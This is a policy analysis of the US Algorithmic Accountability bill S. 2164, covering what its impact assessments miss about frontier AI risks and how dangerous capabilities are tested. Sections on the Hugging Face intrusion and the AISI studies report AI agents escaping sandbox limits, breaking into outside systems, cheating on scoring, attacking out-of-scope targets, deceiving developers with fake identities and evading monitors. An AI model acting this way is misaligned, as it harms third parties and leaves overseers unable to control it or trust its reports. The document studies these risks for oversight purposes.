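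Ball's objection is stronger against S. 2164 when the business is large. A company that owns 400 dental practices would have to record the intended purpose of any automated system it introduces for critical decisions, under section 4(a)(1)(D), and report that purpose to the FTC, under section 5(1)(C). Complying is easy for a pricing model that head office has chosen. But suppose 6,000 employees have a general assistant on their computers, and one office manager asks it to compare two candidates for a receptionist's job. An augmented critical decision process can be any "activity" that uses an automated system to make a critical decision, so her question might need its own assessment and advance report.

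No company can report in advance on a use that nobody has thought of. This company would probably forbid such questions, as Ball predicts, or quietly ignore the law. The bill offers some relief, because companies must do the assessment tasks only "to the extent possible" and the FTC must write guidelines on which systems to assess first. But neither provision clearly exempts the office manager's question.

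The bill is also too broad in its coverage of simple tools. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), a summary by Senator Wyden's office of the bill's previous version, includes "simple rules-based automation" among the systems of concern. A large employer that averages three interviewers' scores in a spreadsheet is using computation as a basis for hiring, so on a plain reading of the bill it would have to assess the spreadsheet.

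The software industry group BSA (2024) proposed a narrower test for Colorado, based on whether a system's intended purpose was to make a consequential decision. That test would probably exclude a general-purpose assistant, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their products' purpose as vaguely as possible.

### Two replies to Ball

A reader commenting on the Hyperdimensional essay called it irresponsible to let a system substantially change a business without understanding whether it works. The reader allowed that an impact assessment might be a particularly bad way to check, but thought requiring no check was also bad. This is a good reply about the prices. The dentist in Ball's story wonders whether the model is correct and whether she can trust it, and the performance tests in section 4(a)(4) of S. 2164 are meant to answer questions like these. The reply is weaker for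 invoices, where most mistakes are minor and somebody will notice them.

Wang and Barocas accept much of Ball's premise. A single-purpose model has a defined task and a limited range of inputs, so different evaluators can test it and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no specific task to test, and changing its instructions can greatly change its behavior. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and repair code, uses whose risks have little in common. Rules aimed at all such models would therefore be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

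They draw the opposite conclusion from Ball's, though. They think regulators should generally look at a system's uses and effects, whatever technique it uses. Their example is the European rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to one laboratory method. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also alter a plant's genes but fell outside the rules.

An exemption for foundation models would encourage the same manoeuvre. The retail chain could replace its résumé tool with a chatbot that rejects the same people, and it would no longer have to assess anything. This seems a decisive argument against exempting every use of a foundation model, but a less decisive one against exempting the developer, as long as the chain must still assess how it uses the model.

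Wang and Barocas allow rules based on a model's technical properties only when rules about use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms. Their examples of catastrophic harm include bioweapons and losing control of advanced AI. Their argument for regulating uses therefore doesn't support stretching a law like S. 2164 to cover those dangers.

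### Testing fairness without a single use

Once the chain has chosen an instruction for ranking cashiers, it can compare pass rates between groups as it would for any other tool. It would need to repeat the test whenever someone changed the instruction, such as by adding that the store wants "energetic" people. The model's developer, however, has no single task to test. Raman, Shen and colleagues conclude in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that nobody can specify a fair outcome for a model without knowing its use. For example, a rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of any other's makes sense for a hiring tool but not for a model writing a poem.

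The developer also cannot simply remove the bias. Raman and colleagues point out that a model altered to avoid racist language might be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes. Researchers do not yet understand how far bias in a base model carries over into the products other companies build on it. The paper therefore recommends that developers study how their training decisions affect later results, or disclose enough for outsiders to do so.

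Under the paper's proposal, companies that deploy a model would disclose how people use it, how it tailors its replies to each user and which social groups those users belong to. Collecting group data can endanger people such as noncitizens, so companies could limit its disclosure to auditors and agencies.

Raman and colleagues also recommend several kinds of evaluation, which differ in when they happen, whether they use real or artificial data, and who carries them out:

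| | The company | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, artificial data | Benchmarks | Bug bounties, which pay people to find faults |
| Before deployment, real data | Tests on historical data | Compliance audits |
| After deployment, artificial data | Simulations | Public red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output |
| After deployment, real data | A/B tests, which compare two versions in use | Incident reports |

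No single method is enough. A benchmark covers only the tasks its designers thought of, and an incident report depends on somebody noticing the harm, which a rejected applicant rarely can. The performance tests in S. 2164 apply before and after deployment, but the bill would not require the chain or the developer to use any of the methods in the right-hand column.

The paper's most useful proposal for a bill like this is that developers disclose which companies use their models and for what kinds of work. If a hiring product discriminated, investigators could then work out whether the fault came from the original model or a later change, and the companies would find it harder to blame each other.

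Disclosure would also expose a harm that separate assessments can miss. If ten large employers rank applicants with the same model, all ten may reject a person it underrates, while each employer studies only its own applicants. S. 2164 does not require a supplier to give the FTC a list of its customers, but the agency could ask for one under section 5(4) if it decided the list was essential for consumer protection.

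## Which risks escape a law about decisions on individuals?

Suppose the FTC requires a large AI developer to assess a model under S. 2164 because employers use it to rank job applicants. The developer does the assessment honestly, finds that the model ranks older women too low, corrects most of the problem and sends the FTC a summary report. The same model might also be able to help a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, but the developer could probably leave that out of the report without breaking the law.

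A cyberattack differs from a biased ranking in who is harmed, when the danger begins, what causes it and who is responsible. Each difference leaves a gap in what the assessment covers. Together, these gaps explain why S. 2164 would have done so little about the events of July 2026, when agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Victims who never applied for anything

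The Congress.gov text of S. 2164 defines an impact assessment as the ongoing study of a system "and its impact on consumers". A consumer is any individual, so the word covers a hospital patient as well as a job applicant. But most of what a company must study makes sense only if the system has evaluated someone. The company must compare scores between groups, keep records of complaints and describe how people can appeal. A patient whose operation the hospital cancels after a cyberattack has no score to compare or decision to appeal. The definition also excludes Hugging Face, power companies and governments, because they are not individuals.

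Some harms come from interactions rather than from any one system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, finds that risks now arise from how models interact with tools, organisations and social networks, as well as from what a single model produces. Automated stock trading is an older example. During a market crash, each trading program may be doing what its owner wanted, so an assessment of any one program might find no fault.

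Noam Kolt, writing in the Washington University Law Review, argues that regulators attend to documented harms and neglect rare, very large ones, which he calls "algorithmic black swans". Researchers can measure biased lending, and victims can describe it, because it has already happened, whereas a disastrous failure of critical infrastructure leaves no such record until it happens. Kolt thinks that people, including lawmakers, tend to overlook improbable disasters, and that conventional risk analysis encourages this by leaving out whatever is hard to quantify. He doesn't expect companies to make up for this neglect, because they are under pressure to build more capable systems than their competitors, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

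Section 4(a)(9) of S. 2164 requires a company to identify any "likely material negative impact" on consumers, which could exclude harms that are improbable but severe. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 10,000 people a year, costing them $2,000 each, or $20 million in all. Another company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that would cost $100 billion. The expected cost of the attack is $100 million a year, five times the cost of the lender's errors. But a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't "likely" in any ordinary sense, so the second company could leave the attack out of its assessment.

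Nobody knows the real probability, which weakens this reasoning. If it were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, and the lender's model would be 20 times worse. Kolt accepts that these events are very hard to predict and recommends that cost-benefit analysis give more weight to the worst outcomes. That would stop regulators from treating an unmeasured risk as zero, but they still wouldn't know which of many imaginable disasters to prepare for.

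Kolt argues that the American and European proposals he reviewed had gaps in their coverage of general-purpose systems, deliberate misuse, and damage to social and political institutions. An assessment of a hiring tool would have the same gaps. He doesn't want lawmakers to do less about bias, which he also considers their responsibility. His categories overlap with it, because he counts the entrenchment of existing inequality among the large-scale harms that AI could cause.

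### Danger that begins in training

S. 2164 lets the FTC write special requirements for particular stages of a system's development. But a developer can't be sure halfway through training what a model will be able to do, and the bill doesn't cover a model that has no expected customers yet.

A law about decisions on individuals doesn't cover how a model is trained, which is a serious omission if dangerous behaviour begins in training. Developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding attempts that succeed. If a model succeeds by cheating, the reward makes it more likely to cheat again.

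Dean Ball, who imagined the dentist with the pricing model, also co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The paper bases much of its case against use-based rules on misalignment, in which models deceive people or pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If training produces these tendencies, they are already present when a business starts using the model, and the business usually can't detect them or do much about them. A misaligned system could also blackmail or defraud its own users, including the business, and a law can't sensibly rely on those users to control it.

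Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can predict which uses of frontier AI will be dangerous, and they think that use-based laws burden much harmless activity. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required assessments of AI systems that could affect access to jobs and services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They concede that some rules about use may still be warranted.

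Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about misalignment is convincing against a law that regulates only users, but less so against S. 2164, which also regulates suppliers. A supplier that trained the model can examine what happened during training. But the bill gives it little reason to look for misalignment. When assessing a model that employers use, the developer would look for faults in hiring, and nothing clearly directs it to check whether the model deceives its testers. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the largest developers as companies, whatever they are building.

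California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, does cover models before release. Large developers must regularly report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

### Actions nobody requested

A civil-rights assessment checks whether a system does its job badly or unfairly, but an agent can do its job well and still cause harm along the way. Suppose the retail chain uses an agent to rank applicants and book interviews. The agent can't open a manager's calendar, so it finds her password in a shared file, logs in as her and books the interview. Section 4(a)(4) lets the chain define success, and if success means inviting the right people on time, the agent gets a perfect score. To find the problem, the chain would also have to check the steps the agent took.

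The bill's privacy tests might help if the agent exposed applicants' personal data, but they would be less useful if it deleted the chain's accounts or attacked a supplier's website.

Unrequested actions can also be rare, whereas bias shows up as a pattern across many decisions. Suppose the agent goes outside its instructions once in every 50,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would have a 98% chance of finding nothing. If the chain ran 200,000 tasks a year, the agent would still go outside its instructions about four times, and one of those actions might expose every applicant's records.

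### Criminals and thieves

An employer usually doesn't want its tool to be biased, so finding the bias may lead the employer to fix it, but a criminal who asks a model to help him make a weapon intends the harm. His request isn't a critical decision, so the law doesn't cover it, and he wouldn't file a report even if the law required one. Any protection has to come from the developer, which can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious accounts or restrict access. The World Internet Conference lists misuse and crime among the most pressing AI risks and says they have already caused considerable harm.

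Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is harder to stop because they can run the model without the developer's monitoring or terms of use. Section 4(a)(3)(B) requires the developer to assess "the information security measures in place" for its system, which could include protection of the weights. But section 4(a)(3) concerns privacy, and its examples are techniques such as differential privacy, so a developer could reasonably read the requirement as covering only the security of applicants' data.

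According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, but only when it results in death or injury. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a theft that no study of a model would reveal. A foreign government could steal an unpublished training method and use it to build its own model, even if every model the developer owned was safe.

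### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards the models needed. It ran them as many separate agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions, entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

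OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had test problems they could not solve honestly and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents wanted the answers, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and attacked anyway, while others refused to take part.

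METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. The records were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and the agents often made mistakes. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the public depends mainly on the company's own account of how well they work.

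No criminal was behind the attack, but it had all the other features that a hiring assessment would miss. The main victim was a company, and the harm came from actions that OpenAI had not requested. The danger also began in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training reinforced the probing. One of its teams saw signs of trouble in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

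These facts support Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about training, but a later experiment complicates their point about use. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. So the conditions in which a model runs can matter a great deal, even if the tendency comes from training. But OpenAI had designed those conditions, and few customers could have done the same. The experiment also suggests that an assessment of the public product might have found almost nothing wrong.

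Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, objects to treating the intrusion as a mere technical failure. OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, chose the test and chose to run it without the usual safeguards. Branch calls the result a foreseeable failure of governance. This is a useful correction, because "nobody requested it" can sound like "nobody is responsible". A law could require a developer to justify each of those choices before a test begins. S. 2164 would not have done so:

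| Provision of S. 2164 | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|
| Section 2(2), automated decision system | Probably. OpenAI used the test results to decide on safeguards. |
| Section 2(9), deployment | Perhaps. A test is a use of the model, but section 4(a)(4) distinguishes "test conditions" from "deployed conditions". |
| Section 2(8), critical decision | No. The agents were not deciding anyone's access to a job, a loan or a home. |
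| Section 3(b)(1)(A), duty to assess | Not for the research model, which had no expected customers. Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. |
| Sections 3(b)(1)(D) and (E), reports to the FTC | Only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the report would have been about uses such as hiring. |
| Section 3(b)(1)(H), duty to reduce harm | No. It covers harm from a process that makes critical decisions. |

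Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The bill would therefore have required OpenAI to study a model responsible for only a small part of the attack, and to study it mostly as a tool for employers and lenders.

### How far the safety clauses stretch

A determined FTC could extend S. 2164 further, because section 2(8)(I) lets it add new kinds of critical decision, and access to AI might qualify as an important enough opportunity. For example, OpenAI runs a programme that gives trusted security specialists access to its models for cybersecurity work. If a developer used an automated system to choose who joins such a programme, the FTC could argue that a refusal might damage someone's career.

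The developer would then have to check whether it was turning away qualified people from some groups more often than others. But it would have much less reason to check whether it had admitted a criminal, which is the mistake that endangers everyone else. The FTC could add to the decisions the law covers, but each would have to concern a person's access to something, so the law still wouldn't cover an agent's choice to enter another company's network.

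A better argument relies on Section 4(a)(9). Once the bill covers a model for any reason, the developer must identify any likely material negative impact "of the automated decision system" on consumers. The natural reading limits this to impacts from the use that brought the model under the bill, such as hiring, but the text doesn't state that limit. Criminals may use the same model as employers. If the model could help them attack a hospital, and such an attack were likely, the developer would have to report this on the broader reading, because the patients are individuals and so count as consumers.

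A court might well reject that reading, since the rest of the bill is about critical decisions. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. Even if the FTC won, it would mostly gain information. The bill mentions taking a system off the market or ending its development only as examples of what a company might do, so the FTC could not use the clause to order a withdrawal. OpenAI deactivated its research model after the intrusion without such an order.

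Section 4(a)(6) is the clause best suited to addressing misuse. It requires a company to assess the need for "any guard rail for or limitation on certain uses". A guard rail could be technical, such as training a model to refuse questions about making pathogens. But a developer that considered such training and decided against it would still have complied. The summary report would include only guard rails that the company had stated publicly.

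Two other clauses mention safety directly, but both do less than their wording suggests. Section 4(a)(3)(C) covers "potential future or downstream" effects on the "privacy, safety, or security of consumers". It appears in a list of ways to test "privacy risks", so it probably refers to dangers such as a stalker finding someone's address in a leaked résumé, though read alone it could include an attack that was possible but unlikely. Section 4(a)(11)(E) mentions "personal and public safety" with no reference to privacy. It requires a company to identify tools, standards or security protocols that might improve its system. OpenAI could have listed better monitoring of its tests, but it would not have had to adopt it, and the company decides which of these ideas to share with the FTC.

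The FTC's best option is probably section 4(a)(13), which requires any other study the agency considers appropriate. The FTC could use it to demand a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do at its best in order to find dangerous abilities. This would apply only to models the bill already covers, so a developer's unreleased research model would usually escape. Opponents would say that Congress could not have intended the last item in a list about automated decisions to serve as a cybersecurity law, and courts often interpret such an item in light of the items before it. A later FTC could also repeal the requirement, as the CFPB did with its disparate-impact rule.

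### What a catastrophe law misses

Conversely, a law about catastrophes can miss widespread discrimination. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Suppose a developer's model unfairly rejects 400,000 older women for jobs, and each loses $5,000 in pay. The total loss would be $2 billion, but SB 53 would not treat the bias as a catastrophic risk, because ranking applicants unfairly is not among the kinds of conduct it covers. Skadden lists these as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of a developer or user.

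The developer could therefore publish an excellent plan for catastrophic risks without testing whether its model discriminates. State civil-rights laws and Title VII would still apply, but SB 53, unlike S. 2164, would not require the developer to look for discrimination before anyone sued.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion either. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official in California's emergency services office, told a hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes any of these. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing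 it. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act covered the intrusion and made it reportable. They note that OpenAI disclosed it to European regulators, but warn that the act may not cover the next intrusion.

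## Can the methods of a bias assessment detect dangerous capabilities?

Congress could amend S. 2164 to cover unreleased models and cyberattacks, but developers would still need tests that can detect dangerous capabilities. The bill's methods suit systems that make thousands of similar decisions about people. Some of these methods would also help detect dangerous capabilities, but the main method in a bias assessment, comparing results between groups, would not.

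### Measuring a gap in hiring

Suppose the retail chain's résumé tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women. A common check in employment law is the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the tool fails the check.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and the Congress.gov text of S. 2164 does not adopt it or any other threshold, so the bill has no numerical cutoff for judging whether 0.6 is too low.

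The rule can raise a false alarm when the numbers are small. If the tool scored only 20 men and 20 women and passed 10 of the men and 6 of the women, the ratio would again be 0.6. But a tool that gave everyone the same 40% chance of passing would produce a gap of at least 20 percentage points about one time in four. With 100 men and 100 women, it would do so only about one time in 200. The rule can also miss a real problem. If the tool passed 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio would easily pass at 0.92, even though the tool rejected women five times as often.

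The chain can manage these problems because it gets 200,000 applications a year, and each one produces a result that an analyst can count. The analyst knows beforehand which groups to compare, at least where the chain has recorded them. The analyst can also judge the women's pass rate against the men's, without having to work out what the correct rate would be.

### Why 300 clean runs prove so little

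Now suppose the chain tests an AI agent that books interviews, and the agent stays within its instructions in all 300 independent runs. If the probability of failure in each run is p, the probability of no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The chain can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that.

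Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. For 300 runs, that is about 1%.

A 1% bound might be good enough for booking interviews. But if a popular agent does a million runs a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the chain can't tell from the test which is closer. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean runs. By contrast, 300 applicants would have been more than enough to reveal the gap between men and women.

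The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble actual use. If the chain tested three situations 100 times each, it would learn a lot about those situations but little about others. It would also have to start counting again whenever someone gave the agent a new tool or replaced the underlying model.

Developers are aware of this problem. OpenAI published a safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it released the model in September. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

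### Finding out what a model can do at its best

A test for dangerous abilities has one advantage over a test for rare mistakes. If a model breaks into a well-defended network even once, testers know without statistics that it can. But if the model fails, it might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more time.

The chain should test its résumé tool the way recruiters use it, because that is how applicants will encounter it. A capability evaluation, by contrast, has to measure what a determined and well-funded person could get the model to do, so testers have to try hard to make the model succeed. A developer that gave its model poor tools and only an hour to work could truthfully report that the model had failed every test, but the report would be almost worthless.

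The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a good example in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built with modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

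The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after ten hours, it would have recorded more than half of them as failures. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so even a 24-hour limit would have made it look much less capable than it was. Earlier in 2026, AISI reported that raising the limit on computing changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

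AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities and thinks their real abilities are probably greater.

The result could also exaggerate the danger to real companies. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. AISI also turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An evaluation can therefore underestimate a model in some respects and overestimate it in others. A regulator would need to know the time limits, the tools and the missing defences to interpret the score.

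A model can also get a good score by cheating, as many of OpenAI's agents tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it, and that models did not reliably report this when asked. A résumé tool cannot similarly interfere with the chain's calculation of pass rates.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Even a valid score may not show whether a model would help a person do something dangerous. An uplift trial measures this directly. Researchers give only some participants access to AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results.

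*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

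The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing human cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

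Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The AI group's completion rate was 5.2% and the internet group's was 6.6%, a ratio of 0.79, which would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule in hiring. This does not show that AI held people back, because one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Uplift trials, like bias tests, need outcomes that are common enough to compare. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because the rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

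The trial also did not measure what the models could do at their best. Many participants were not very good at getting help from them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and a beginner might not notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A trained biologist might have got much more help from the same models. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

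On the other hand, the trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. Overall, the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about what those models could do for experts, or about the models of late 2026.

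### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

An agent that can attack a network will not necessarily do so without permission, so testers have to measure its tendency to make unauthorized attacks separately. In September 2026, AISI published a study of this tendency, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al.). The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge, and ran each one five times. The instructions named the systems that the model was allowed to attack. In the scenarios, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the challenge, so no real person or system was at risk.

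The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the project's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra "completed" an attack in 29.2% of runs, but that figure includes attempts that the simulated developers blocked.

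The study also tested a remedy. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks during early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." With this addition, Astra took such actions in 4 of 49 runs. This is a large improvement for a simple change, but an agent that still attacks outside targets in 8% of difficult cases is not safe to run unsupervised.

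In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

The 29% rate does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of it. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have attacked partly because it recognised the simulation. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual, so recognition weakens any inference about real use. Some runs ended before the model had finished an attack, so the rate within these scenarios might have been higher if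 the runs had continued.

OpenAI's results seem to conflict with those of the AISI study. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In the AISI study, Astra attempted attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results could be right, because OpenAI sampled its staff's coding work, whereas AISI chose situations in which honest methods had failed and an attack offered a way forward. A model can behave better on average but worse in the situations that matter most. A regulator that received only OpenAI's average would have concluded that the newer model was safer.

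### Dangers that nobody knows how to test for

AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents, including one in its own laboratory. While comparing seven models on two simulated networks across 122 runs, it found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Turning an incident into a test is a sensible way to check whether a new model repeats an old failure, but it is less useful for finding new kinds of failure. Help Net Security quotes AISI's conclusion that spotting such failures is still "an urgent and open technical question".

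The methods for anticipating misuse are also immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. Under such standards, a company starts by describing what its system is for. The developer of a frontier model must also think of ways other people could misuse it, and the paper finds that most organisations do not list these systematically.

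Because a frontier model's abilities depend on its instructions and tools, an old result may no longer hold once a customer connects the model to a new tool. The chain can repeat its comparison of pass rates in an afternoon, but repeating the biology trial would take another eight weeks and another 150 people.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems by cause but propose no solutions. Some problems reflect a lack of scientific agreement, while in other cases experts agree on what to do but companies don't do it. A law can help more with poor implementation than with missing science. Congress could require developers to list foreseeable misuses, but it could not create a reliable test for an unknown failure by requiring one.

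Expert judgement is not a good substitute for testing. Before the biology trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but about 5% did. AISI made the opposite mistake with Zero Energy, expecting too little from AI in hacking. Because experts have erred in both directions, regulators probably can't correct for their errors by always assuming the worst or always discounting the warnings.

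### What frontier testers could borrow

Several requirements in section 4 of S. 2164 would be useful for frontier models, with some changes:

| Method in the bill | For a résumé tool | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Study the existing process before replacing it, section 4(a)(1) | Compare the tool with the recruiters it replaces | Compare people who have the model with people who don't |
| Define successful performance, section 4(a)(4)(A) | State whether success means agreement with recruiters or good later job performance | State which result would count as dangerous |
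| Compare test results with actual use, section 4(a)(4)(D) | Check whether pass rates in the trial match those in real hiring | Check whether an agent stays within its instructions as often in use as in simulations |
| Record harms left in place and the reasons, section 4(a)(9)(C) | Explain why a gap between groups remains | Explain why the company released a model with a known dangerous tendency |

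The biology trial shows how much a baseline matters. More than two-thirds of the beginners with AI grew human cells, which would have sounded alarming if the researchers had studied only that group. But more than half of those without AI also succeeded. The bill's requirement to study the old process would encourage such comparisons, although it would not require a randomised trial.

The developer's choice of baseline could also hide a danger. Suppose five developers each compare their new model with the best model a rival already sells. Each could truthfully report that its model adds little, even if the five releases together made attacks much easier. A comparison with people who have no AI, like the one in the biology trial, would avoid this problem.

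Companies should also define success before they see the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not present the more striking result for cell growth as their main finding. S. 2164 requires a company to document its measure of success, but the requirement would be more useful if the company had to choose that measure before testing. Otherwise, a frontier developer could respond to a worrying result by deciding that the test had never measured anything important.

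Comparing tests with actual use could show how well a developer's safeguards work. AISI tested Astra without its classifiers, and OpenAI's customers use it with them, so a large difference in behaviour would be encouraging. OpenAI could make this comparison because it monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to. Few flags in actual use might therefore mean either that the model rarely misbehaves or that the monitors miss most of its misbehaviour.

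A record of known problems would help whoever tests the next model. For example, the record for Astra could include the four attacks that happened after the researchers clarified the instructions, along with the company's reasons for thinking its other safeguards were good enough. Section 4(a)(9)(C) would need new wording for this, because it covers only likely harms to consumers.

### Methods that do not carry over

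The four-fifths rule has no sensible equivalent for a cyberattack. A developer could measure how much its model helps attackers of different races or ages, but a model that helped them all equally would get a perfect ratio of 1 and still be dangerous. Comparing the victims would not help much either, since an attack that closed a hospital would be a disaster even if it harmed every group of patients equally. Testers learn more by comparing different models, or the same model under different instructions, as AISI did with Astra.

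Complaints, which S. 2164 requires companies to document, are also a poor signal of dangerous capabilities. A rejected applicant knows which company rejected her, but the victim of a cyberattack will rarely know which model wrote the malicious code, and the attacker won't complain that the model helped him.

The nearest equivalent to a complaint may be in an agent's own records. Anyone who had read Astra's requests for permission would have known something was wrong before the attack began. But the two older models never asked for permission in the scenarios the researchers checked, and GPT-5.6 Sol still attempted some attacks. So an absence of requests would be no more reassuring than an absence of complaints.

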